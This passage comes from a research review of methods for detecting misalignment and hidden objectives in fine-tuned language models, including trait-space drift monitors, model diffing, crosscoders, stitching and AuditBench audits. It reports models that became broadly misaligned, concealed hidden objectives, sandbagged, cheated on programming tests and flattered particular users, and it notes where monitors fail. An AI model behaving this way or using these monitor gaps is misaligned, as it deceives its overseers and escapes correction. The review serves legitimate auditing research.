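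Zhang and colleagues also tried to evade REEF by fine-tuning a copy to be dissimilar to the original, but this ruined the copy's general abilities. This is reassuring for tracing stolen models, though Davari and colleagues had manipulated CKA in image classifiers with little loss of accuracy. Zhang's result does not protect against someone hiding a changed goal, because that person would want the similarity score to stay high.

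### Monitoring drift along chosen traits

Since the two versions share coordinates, a researcher can choose directions in advance and measure movement along each one. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, leads a model to behave harmfully on many other topics.

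They began by finding a direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that told the model to display it and five that told it to do the opposite. They combined every system prompt with the same 30 questions and recorded the activations at the last token of the input, in one layer. This gave 150 activation vectors for the trait and 150 against it. The trait's direction d is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

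$$d_t = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}\rVert}.$$

All seven directions come from the model before fine-tuning and stay fixed afterwards. To choose the layer, the researchers looked for one where adding candidate directions to the model's activations strongly changed its answers without making them incoherent.

During fine-tuning, they saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every ten steps and gave it 115 neutral prompts, such as a request to explain how neural networks learn. They averaged the activations over the prompts and measured how far the average had moved along each direction since the start:

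$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \frac{\left(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\right)\cdot d_t}{\lVert \bar h^{(0)}\rVert}.$$

Here k is the checkpoint, and dividing by the size of the original average makes different models comparable. The result is seven numbers per checkpoint, which measure the uniform shift that CKA removes.

In the last step, Nghiem and colleagues used the seven numbers to predict each checkpoint's misalignment rate. They measured the actual rate by asking the checkpoint 72 open-ended questions and having GPT-4o grade the answers, and they called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned. To make the predictions, they fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The calibration runs used four datasets: insecure code, a mixture with some harmful requests, bad medical advice and ordinary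 mathematics.

The monitor was tested on three held-out datasets, which gave 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. The table compares the monitor with others that used different measurements.

| What the monitor measured | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along the seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along one "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
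| Movement along the main axis of drift | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Size of the change in average activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The monitor based only on size raised as many false alarms as the seven-trait monitor but missed 52 dangerous checkpoints instead of 4. A monitor using seven directions unrelated to alignment, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and monitors using random sets of seven missed 43.9%. The seven-trait monitor's advantage therefore depended on which directions it used, not just on using seven numbers instead of one.

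#### Large changes from harmless training

One axis explained 78.6% of the variation in drift across the calibration runs. Movement along it mainly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. Position on this axis was not enough to detect danger, however. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B had moved equally far along it (about 0.49) but had different profiles across the seven traits, and one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

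The overall direction in which fine-tuning moves a model's activations isn't enough by itself to distinguish harmful training from harmless training. In Llama and Gemma, training on harmless mathematics and training on bad medical advice moved the activations in almost the same direction, and the main difference was how far they moved.

A matched experiment provides the clearest evidence that harmless training can cause large changes. Nghiem and colleagues took prompts about extreme sports, paired with answers that endorsed reckless behaviour, and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They trained copies of each model on either the reckless or the safe answers, with the same prompts and settings. Models trained on the reckless answers had misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4% on the test questions, compared with 0% to 0.5% for those trained on the safe ones. Yet in Llama,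 the safe answers caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones. The monitor still distinguished the two versions, predicting 3.4% misalignment for the safe one and 16.3% for the reckless one.

Across all the checkpoints in this experiment, it missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. It missed six dangerous checkpoints in total, including four of the eight from Qwen. All six had misalignment rates between 6.1% and 8.3%, or about four to six answers out of 72, so a few different answers could have changed their labels.

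Drift also builds up over long training runs. In 626-step runs on Alpaca, a harmless dataset of instructions, an alarm based on the main axis alone flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. A version that also accounted for the number of training steps flagged no Alpaca checkpoints for three of the four models and 2.8% for the fourth, and it still caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice.

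#### Where the monitor fails

The monitor rarely gives early warning. Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, it raised an alarm before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. It is therefore mainly useful for deciding, with little computation, which checkpoints to test.

Calibration requires enough examples of dangerous models. When the researchers left the medical advice out of the calibration data and used it only for testing, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. The calibration examples need not cover the same topic as the test data, though. In a later analysis, the researchers left out all the datasets of harmful advice but included the reckless sports answers, and the monitor missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 68% without the sports answers.

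The monitor's performance also depended on the fine-tuning method. The main experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals frozen. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. Drift levelled off within 10 steps instead of building up over about 60, and the monitor's predictions were too low. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have reduced the misses to 8.9%, but the researchers found that value using the test results.

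A monitor calibrated on some models can fail on others. The monitor calibrated on the original four models caught every dangerous checkpoint from Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, but none from a Qwen model of the same size. Recalibrating on the Qwen model reduced the misses to 16.4%. Even rewording the system prompts that define the traits raised the misses on the original models from 1.8% to 8.8%.

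The monitor failed most seriously on models that were already misaligned before the monitored training began. It missed every dangerous checkpoint, and recalibration did not give a useful balance between misses and false alarms. The method measures movement from the starting point, so it is naturally weak at detecting harmful changes that happened earlier, and shared coordinates help an auditor only if the original model is trustworthy.

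### How often an alarm would be right

In the main test, 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous, because Nghiem and colleagues chose most of the datasets to cause misalignment. With so many dangerous checkpoints, 98% of the alarms were correct. A company that fine-tunes models on ordinary data would expect far fewer dangerous checkpoints, and so a smaller share of correct alarms.

Suppose that one checkpoint in 100 is dangerous and the monitor's error rates stay the same. Out of 10,000 checkpoints, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor flags about 98 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 safe ones, or 198. The share of alarms that are right is

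$$\frac{98}{98+198} \approx 0.33,$$

or about a third. If one checkpoint in 1,000 is dangerous, it falls to about 5%.

A monitor with these error rates would still save a lot of work. The developer would run the behavioural test on about 296 checkpoints instead of 10,000 and find 98 of the 100 dangerous ones. A checkpoint without an alarm would have only about a 1 in 5,400 chance of being dangerous. But an alarm alone would not be enough to conclude that a model is misaligned.

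The estimate that one third of alarms are correct is rough, because it depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.4% to 4.4%, so the share of correct alarms could range from 71% down to 18%. The interval is wide because the 468 checkpoints came from only 36 training runs, and checkpoints from the same run resemble one another.

All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous, and none in the 12 runs that stayed safe. If that pattern held more widely, false alarms would be rarer among harmless runs than the calculation assumes. But with only 12 safe runs, the true rate could still be as high as 22% of harmless runs, and all 12 used the same dataset of number sequences. A developer would need to test the monitor on many varied harmless runs before relying on it, just as comparisons between separate agents need a baseline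 from several seeds.

### Drift under different training methods

Most fine-tuning is meant to teach a useful skill, so any effect on a model's alignment is accidental. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, measured these effects on 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, sycophancy, corrigibility and power-seeking. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics or programming problems, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with answers a computer could check.

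Supervised fine-tuning changed the alignment scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points in either direction, compared with 1.53 for reinforcement learning. Across the 60 combinations of model and measure, supervised fine-tuning improved 28 scores, worsened 30 and left two unchanged. An alarm based on the total amount of change would therefore respond about as strongly to improvements as to deterioration.

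A penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities reduced these shifts. In two of the models, the strongest penalty cut the average change on a more detailed set of measures from 4.68 points to 2.29. The penalty reduced beneficial changes as well as harmful ones because it depends only on the distance from the original.

To see whether the activations changed too, Elcock and colleagues collected pairs of examples for seven concepts, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic continuations of the same text. For each concept, they compared the distance between the average activations of the two kinds of example before and after training:

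$$\text{separation ratio} = \frac{\lVert\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}\rVert_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{\lVert\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}\rVert_{\text{original}}}.$$

A ratio below 1 means the model separates the two kinds of example less widely after fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the ratio for several concepts, including refusal, while reinforcement learning left most ratios close to 1.

Changes in the ratio correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts, with strengths from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. These correlations are strong but hard to use without further tests. The correlation was positive for refusal and negative for power-seeking and sycophancy, so an auditor can't tell from the ratio alone whether a model has become better or worse. Part of the correlation may arise because supervised fine-tuning changed both activations and behaviour a lot,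 while reinforcement learning changed neither much. The ratio is also not adjusted for the overall size of the activations, so it could fall just because all of them shrank.

During supervised fine-tuning, some alignment scores, such as those for sycophancy, got worse early on and then partly recovered, but the activations kept moving further from the original model's. On these measures, the later models behaved more like the original than they had earlier in fine-tuning, but they had not gone back to the way it worked internally.

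The small changes from reinforcement learning do not show that it is safe in general. Elcock and colleagues rewarded correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems, and they point out that flawed rewards can teach a model sycophancy or deception. A high CKA score after reinforcement learning would not rule out either.

#### Fine-tuned models from the public

Nghiem and colleagues trained all their models with similar recipes. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tried to detect safety changes in 213 fine-tuned models that other people had shared on Hugging Face. They compared each model's answers to 1,523 harmful requests with those of the model it was fine-tuned from, and labelled the fine-tuned model safer, riskier or unchanged in each of 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and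 fraud. They then trained probes to predict these labels from the fine-tuned models' activations.

On new models in familiar categories, the probes were right 66% of the time for versions of Qwen3-14B and 51% for versions of Gemma3-12B. Always giving the most common label from training would have been right 65% and 54% of the time, though the probes recognised the less common labels much better than this rule. When the categories were also new, the probes were slightly less accurate than the rule for both model families.

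Yoshida and colleagues also trained small add-on modules that let a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in words. The best version received the original weights' output and the change due to fine-tuning as separate inputs. In the hardest test on Qwen3-14B, where both models and categories were new, it scored 32.5 out of 100 on a measure that weights five labels equally. A version that received only the sum of the two inputs scored 17.5. This supports giving the module the output of the shared starting point as a separate input, although a score of 32.5 is far from reliable.

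Their task was harder than detecting emergent misalignment because it involved smaller changes, many kinds of training data and a separate answer for each category. It was also closer to what an auditor of public models would face.

### Comparing a misaligned model with two earlier versions

A second reference model can help show where a fine-tuned model has moved. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, trained only to predict text; the instruct model, trained further to be a helpful and safe assistant; and a misaligned model, made by fine-tuning the instruct model on insecure code. Giordani hypothesised that the insecure code had eroded the assistant training and let the base model's behaviour return.

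For each layer l, Giordani averaged the activations on the first 64 tokens of the answers in the insecure-code dataset and took the difference between the instruct and base models:

$$v_l = \mu_l^{\text{instruct}} - \mu_l^{\text{base}}.$$

The misaligned model's activations, projected onto this direction, were close to the instruct model's in the early layers and moved gradually towards the base model's in deeper layers.

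The output probabilities fit this account. When Giordani gave all three models a harmful answer about killing dangerous people, the base and misaligned models assigned it similar probabilities, both much higher than the instruct model's.

The layer-by-layer result is weaker evidence for erosion than it may seem, because instruction tuning changes a model's format, tone and style as well as its safety, and the direction v includes all of these changes. A model fine-tuned to reply with only code might move back along v because it had stopped writing like an assistant.

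A projection onto one direction also doesn't measure movement in directions perpendicular to it. Suppose the base model is at (0, 0) and the instruct model is at (1, 0), so that v lies along the horizontal axis. If the misaligned model is at (0.5, 2), its projection is halfway back to the base model, but most of its movement is perpendicular to v. It is about 2.06 units from each of the other two models, which are only 1 unit apart. The projection would be the same if the misaligned model were at (0.5, 0), where erosion would explain all of its movement. Reporting the model's distance from the v axis as well as its position along it would distinguish the two cases.

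### Changed traits and changed objectives

If erosion is the right explanation, a misaligned model has lost some of its restraint but may not have acquired a new goal. A changed trait, a loss of restraint and a changed objective could all produce the same harmful answers to test questions.

Movement along a trait direction doesn't show whether a model has learned a new objective. One of the prompts used to find the power-seeking direction begins, "You seek to maximize your own influence and control." Movement along that direction means that the model's activations have become more like those of a model following this instruction. The model might be imitating such a character's manner without working towards anything.

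The monitor can work without measuring a particular motive. Nghiem and colleagues found that using only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility led to the same decisions on the test data as using all seven traits. Using honesty alone missed only 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints. They advise treating the traits as a joint set of coordinates rather than as seven separate readings of a model's character. The random forest learned to predict misaligned answers, so its output estimates behaviour.

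The training objective does not reliably indicate what changed either. Giordani compared the insecure-code dataset with an educational version that had the same answers but prompts requesting insecure code for a legitimate purpose. Fine-tuning on either would use the same loss formula and reward the same output, yet the weight updates implied by the two datasets were often unrelated or opposed. Betley and colleagues, who first reported emergent misalignment, had earlier found that only the version without the educational framing made models broadly misaligned.

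Showing that a model's objective has changed, and that it hasn't only lost a restraint, would require situations where the two explanations predict different behaviour. A model that has only lost its restraint should do harm when a request or question invites it, whereas a model with a harmful objective should also pursue that objective over many steps, even when this takes extra effort and nobody has asked. Nghiem and colleagues used 72 questions that each call for a single answer, which cannot distinguish between the two.

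An objective could also change without much drift. The monitor averages activations over 115 neutral prompts, so a new goal that changed the activations on only one of them would move the average by 1/115 of that change. A goal that the model pursued only when it saw an opportunity might not affect any of the 115. Nghiem and colleagues did not test deliberately hidden behaviour or models that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

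## Finding out what a difference means

An auditor who finds a low similarity score between two agents knows that they differ, but not how, or whether the difference affects their behaviour. To connect the score to a goal, the auditor has to locate the difference, describe it, test whether it affects behaviour, and find situations in which the suspected goals require different actions.

### Locating the difference

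To find the layer, a researcher computes the score at every layer and looks for the first one where it falls below the range for agents that differ only in seed. To find the inputs, the researcher usually does better to compare pairs of inputs than single ones. For example, after the best rotation, each of agent A's eight states is at the same squared distance, 8, from agent B's version of it, so no single state stands out.

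The distances between states are more revealing. Agent A's squared distance is 32 larger than B's for the eight pairs of states that differ in the coin but not the wall, and 32 smaller for the eight pairs that differ in the wall but not the coin. The two distances are equal for the other 12 pairs. Someone who had never thought of the coin and the wall as rival goals could discover them by looking at what the 16 pairs with unequal distances have in common.

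With language models, the researcher also has to find the tokens at which the models differ. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They replaced the chat model's middle-layer activations with the base model's, ran the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. Then they restored the chat model's own activations, but only at the special tokens that mark where a message begins or ends. This removed at least half of the divergence near the start of the answer. Much of the difference between the two models therefore lay at a few tokens that have no meaning of their own.

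A researcher who looks only for the largest change may pick the wrong layer. A transformer layer adds its output to what it receives, so a change that enters at layer 10 may still be present, and may have grown, at layer 30. Swapping activations reduces this risk because it measures the effect on the output. But a swap at layer 30 also restores everything that layers 10 to 29 contributed, so the researcher has to repeat the swap at several depths.

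### Naming the difference

If the auditor already has candidate goals, probes are the simplest way to check for them. The auditor lists variables that each goal would require, such as the positions of the coin and the wall, and trains a probe for each variable on each agent's activations. The auditor must then compare the accuracy of these probes with that of probes trained on the raw observation.

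A transformer agent with about 5 million weights was trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, to gather resources, fight monsters and make tools. Linear probes on its activations predicted with high accuracy which of several goals it might be pursuing. But probes trained on the observation alone were about as accurate, because an agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the best next step obvious. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue those goals. Similarly, a probe on an early layer of a CoinRun agent could probably find the coin because it is on the screen. Finding that the coin's position is still readable in one agent's late layers but no longer in the other's would be more informative.

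#### Subtracting activations

Probes find only what the auditor thought to look for. Model diffing starts from the difference between two models and tries to interpret it. The simplest version is subtraction, which works when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other. Several of the same researchers tested it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025). They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, and computed the average change in activations halfway through the network at each of the first five tokens:

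$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\rm ft}_j(x_n) - h^{\rm base}_j(x_n)\right).$$

Here h is the activation vector at token j of text xₙ. The result is a uniform shift, which CKA discards. To interpret this shift vector, the researchers inserted it into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a token, and recorded which words the model predicted. They also added a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. One Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. It predicted "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" when its vector was inserted into the prompt, and it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cats when the vector was added to its activations.

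The researchers then gave these activation results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With five questions to each pair of models, it identified the broad subject for 91% of them. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. With the results, its answers scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail on 30% of the models, compared with 1% without them.

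This success probably overstates what subtraction can do. Nearly all the models were trained on examples with a single theme, such as a false theory of cake baking, so they could reduce their training loss by representing that theme all the time. When the researchers removed the shift by restoring the original activations along its direction, all three models they tested predicted the fine-tuning data worse, but two of them predicted ordinary text better, which suggests overfitting. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5's average mark no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. Broad training to make a chat assistant left few traces or none. Also, a clear theme in the difference shows what a model was trained on, but the model may pursue something else.

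Comparing outputs can work better than subtracting activations. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run ordinary text through both models and list, at each position, the 100 or so tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning. They count how often each token appears on these lists. A token counts even if it is still far too unlikely for the model to write, so the method can find changes that never appear in an answer. When the fine-tuning texts were mixed with unrelated ones, the method found more relevant tokens than subtracting activations did at every ratio tested, including two unrelated texts for each fine-tuning text. Its results also helped GPT-5 more. The method needs no access to activations, but both models must use the same tokens.

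#### Crosscoders

An average difference merges everything that fine-tuning changed. A crosscoder tries to separate the changes by learning one dictionary of features for both models. On each input it gives every feature j a single activity fⱼ, which is zero for most features, and reconstructs each model's activations with that model's own vectors:

$$h^{\rm base} \approx b^{\rm base} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\rm base}, \qquad h^{\rm chat} \approx b^{\rm chat} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\rm chat}.$$

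A feature that matters only to the chat model should have a long vector for the chat model and a vector close to zero for the base model. Researchers measure this with

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\rm chat}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\rm base}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\rm chat}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\rm base}\rVert\right)}\right),$$

which is 1 for a chat-only feature and 0.5 for one that both models represent equally strongly.

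Minder and colleagues showed that the original version of the method creates false chat-only features. To keep most features inactive, it adds a penalty proportional to the lengths of the vectors. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, the feature's activity is fixed at 1, and the penalty has a weight of 1. For a concept of strength s, training chooses the length d that minimises

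$$(s-d)^2 + d,$$

so d = s − 0.5. The crosscoder gives the feature a length of 0.5 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. Δ is then 1, although the concept's real strengths would give 0.75. A second error occurs when the crosscoder reconstructs the base model's version of a concept from other features, which also makes the concept look new.

To detect these errors, they measured how well each supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the original method failed this test. An alternative called BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of the most active features instead of penalizing length, and most of its chat-only features were genuine. Some responded to false statements by the user, some to questions about the model's own feelings, and others to particular kinds of harmful request.

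They also tested whether the features affected the output by adding them to the base model's activations and feeding the result into the chat model's later layers. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ, the top half reduced the KL divergence from the chat model by 50% near the start of an answer, and the bottom half reduced it by 6%. With the original method, a high Δ did not identify the more important features. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the improved crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as its features did, so those features could miss what an auditor is looking for.

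Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. Jiralerspong and Bricken used them to compare Llama and Qwen. The feature for Chinese Communist Party narratives appeared in all three runs with different seeds, but a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in only two. In another pair of models, they found an unexpected feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

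Most features their method assigned to only one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so they recommend using it for screening, followed by other tests. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also reports that many features in the slots reserved for one model represent concepts that both models share. Even a genuinely exclusive feature shows only that one model represents something in its own way. For example, Llama may contain as much information about the Chinese Communist Party as Qwen does.

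A language model that reads the two models' answers may describe their differences as well as these internal methods do. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that an improved version of this approach performed about as well as a method based on a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary of features learned from a single model. The language model also tended to describe differences more abstractly, which may suit a search for goals. But it can describe only differences that appear in the answers it reads.

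### Testing whether the difference affects behaviour

A difference can be real and correctly named without affecting what an agent does. For example, agent A represents the wall whether or not any later layer uses that information. To find out whether a difference affects behavior, a researcher has to change something inside one of the agents and see whether it acts differently.

#### Model stitching

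If f≤ᵢ is one network up to layer i, and g>ⱼ is another network after layer j, model stitching combines them into a network that computes

$$g_{>j}\left(T\left(f_{\le i}(x)\right)\right),$$

where T is a small map, usually affine, that translates between the two sets of activations. To locate a difference in goals, the researcher could combine a coin agent's early layers with a wall agent's late layers and test the result on levels that separate the coin from the wall. If the combined agent heads for the wall, the late layers probably determine the goal.

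Researchers have combined game-playing agents in this way for a different purpose, to build agents for new conditions. For example, an agent that has to drive slowly against a green background might combine early layers trained on that background with late layers trained to drive slowly. *R3L* (2024) reports that directly connecting parts of independently trained agents does not work, because each agent develops its own internal format. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) adds a map between the formats. In LunarLander, the map improved on direct connection, but the combined agents still did much worse than agents trained as a whole. If a combined agent fails, the researcher can't tell whether the two halves have different goals or the map is poor.

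Success can also be misleading, depending on how the researcher fits T. One method trains T to make the combined network do the task. Suppose the task is to reach coins, and the late layers come from a copy of agent A that avoids them. Training could make T reverse the sign of the coin signal, which would make the coin-avoiding layers seek coins. The stitched agent would succeed even though the two agents have opposite goals. Direct matching instead fits T to make the translated activations as close as possible to the second network's own activations on the same inputs. In this example, T would leave the coin signal alone, and the stitched agent would avoid coins.

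Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested both methods on ten ResNet-18 image classifiers and ten vision transformers. For each method, they checked how often a layer scored as most similar to itself, and how often it scored as most similar to the corresponding layer of a network with a different seed.

| Measure | Same layer, ResNet-18 | Same layer, transformer | Other seed, ResNet-18 | Other seed, transformer |
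|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, trained on the task | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

In the transformers, when the stitching transformation T was trained on the task, some other layer usually came out as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to T producing activations that are unlike any the receiving layers normally get but happen to yield the right answer. *Model Stitching* (2023) had already reported that a layer could be stitched successfully to all the proportionally earlier layers of another network, although the researchers had expected this to work for only a few neighbouring layers.

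Direct matching is therefore better for an audit, and the auditor should stitch in both directions. Almudévar and Ortega point out that a good map in one direction shows only that the first network's layer contains what the second network's late layers need. If agent A represents both the coin and the wall and agent B represents only the wall, A's early layers can supply B's late layers, but the reverse fails because B's early layers don't represent the coin.

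#### Steering along the shift

A researcher can add the average change in activations caused by fine-tuning to the original model and see whether it begins to behave like the fine-tuned one. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 harmless answers on topics such as choosing farm animals by sex for breeding. The models then began to recommend choosing people by sex. On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Training on advice to share research data similarly led models to recommend sharing private data.

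For each layer l, the researchers computed the average change at the last token of the training questions,

$$s^l = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat h^l_{\rm last} - h^l_{\rm last}\right],$$

where ĥ comes from the fine-tuned model and h from the original. They added a multiple of this vector to the original model's activations at every token of the test questions and in every layer. The original model then gave significantly more misaligned answers than it did with a random vector, although its weights had not changed.

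A random vector is a weak control, however. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* notes that later layers may not respond to most random directions, and instead uses the difference between the model's own activations at two random tokens. The result also shows only that the shift is enough to cause the behaviour. Testing whether the fine-tuned model depends on the shift requires removing it, as in the cake-baking experiments.

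Bakman and colleagues made a related change during training. They suspected that the models were treating the training and test questions alike, so they subtracted the average activations for the test questions from those for the training questions. Misalignment fell substantially in most settings. Part of that drop may have occurred because the models also learned the training answers slightly less well. Their average loss was 1.32 instead of 0.94, compared with 3.99 before training.

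The directions associated with misalignment in the three domains studied were nearly perpendicular, so fixed trait directions, which worked for emergent misalignment, might miss such changes. The models had applied an acceptable habit in the wrong context, and steering along the shift reproduced that habit. The experiments gave no sign of a new goal.

#### Transplanting weights

The difference between two agents may be easier to transfer through their weights than through their activations. After failing to redirect the Craftax agent with probes, researchers fine-tuned copies of it on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of a copy's 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) into the original agent was enough for it to earn as much of the new reward as the copy did, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

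This is direct evidence that a small set of weights can change what an agent does, but it doesn't show that those weights contain a goal. The agent seemed to have a separate set of weights for each behaviour, with no common place to insert an arbitrary goal. The researchers thought fine-tuning had probably strengthened immediate reactions, such as attacking a nearby cow, without any long-term planning to reach cows. A transplant could also transfer a skill rather than a goal. One way to check for a goal is to place the cows where the agent can reach one only by giving up another reward or by taking several steps while the cows are out of sight.

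The method also requires agents that share their starting weights, since the units of separately trained agents don't correspond.

### Designing a behavioural test

Once the auditor has named two candidate goals, the most decisive test is a situation where the goals require different actions. The auditor writes down what each goal predicts, chooses inputs where the predictions differ, and runs both the suspect agent and a reference agent on them. The researchers who recorded from two monkeys did something similar when they regrouped the animals' reaction times by shape and by rule.

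A few trials can give stronger evidence than a similarity score. Suppose that, when the coin and the wall are in opposite directions, a coin-seeking agent reaches the coin first on 80% of levels and a wall-seeking agent does so on 20%. Each level where the suspect reaches the wall first multiplies the odds that it seeks the wall by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each level where it reaches the coin first divides them by 4. If it reaches the wall first on eight of ten independent levels, the odds rise by a factor of 4⁶, or 4,096. The low similarity score in the earlier example raised the odds of different goals only tenfold.

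Testing directly for a suspected difference can reveal what general tests miss. After training on the breeding data, Llama-3-8B gave misaligned answers to 51.1% of the questions about gender equality, but to only 1.8% of the usual questions for emergent misalignment. Its rates on two broader safety tests were 0.4% and 3.3%, so an auditor who used only those three tests would have passed the model.

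A test that distinguishes two candidate goals can still mislead if the agent has neither goal. For example, an agent that avoids enemies might reach the wall first because the enemies are near the coin, and the calculation would then count each level as evidence for the wall. Moving the enemies as well would reveal this. The agent must also be able to perceive both options, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents often could not. For a language model, distinguishing a harmful objective from a loss of restraint may take more than one turn.

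### Audits of models with hidden objectives

Researchers have tested auditing methods on language models that they trained to have a hidden objective. In a 2025 exercise, a model learned 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. The model's hidden objective was to exploit these supposed preferences, and it also learned to conceal this. Three of four teams found the objective. In a later exercise, an auditing team had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and classified only one correctly.

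Exercises with human teams are hard to repeat, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and also trained them not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

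| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings that the model's answers must begin with | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. Five tools that did, including sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. Those models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had been trained less strongly not to confess to it. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the tools that used internals reduced the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

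Internal tools helped most when their output gave the investigator a topic to ask about. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts using ordinary chat. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts. With two of the tools that generate many prompts, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

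Another model gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback, and no internal tool found this. When the investigator made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared the feedback the model gave people from different companies, a comparison that separates the candidate explanations.

The investigator sometimes failed to identify a behavior even when it had the right clue. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. It also had clear descriptions of a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but mistook this for flattery.

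None of the five internal tools compared a model with the original Llama, so *AuditBench* doesn't show whether such a comparison would have helped. Kocher and colleagues come closer to an answer. They applied their logit comparison to an open replication of the model with 52 false beliefs, and found tokens related to at least a third of those beliefs. These included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", each of which appears in one of the beliefs, and the names of several chemical elements, which fit a belief that reward models prefer answers that give an element's atomic number. Using Spanish or multilingual text also revealed words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. The most frequent tokens included several versions of "AI", the common theme of the 52 beliefs.

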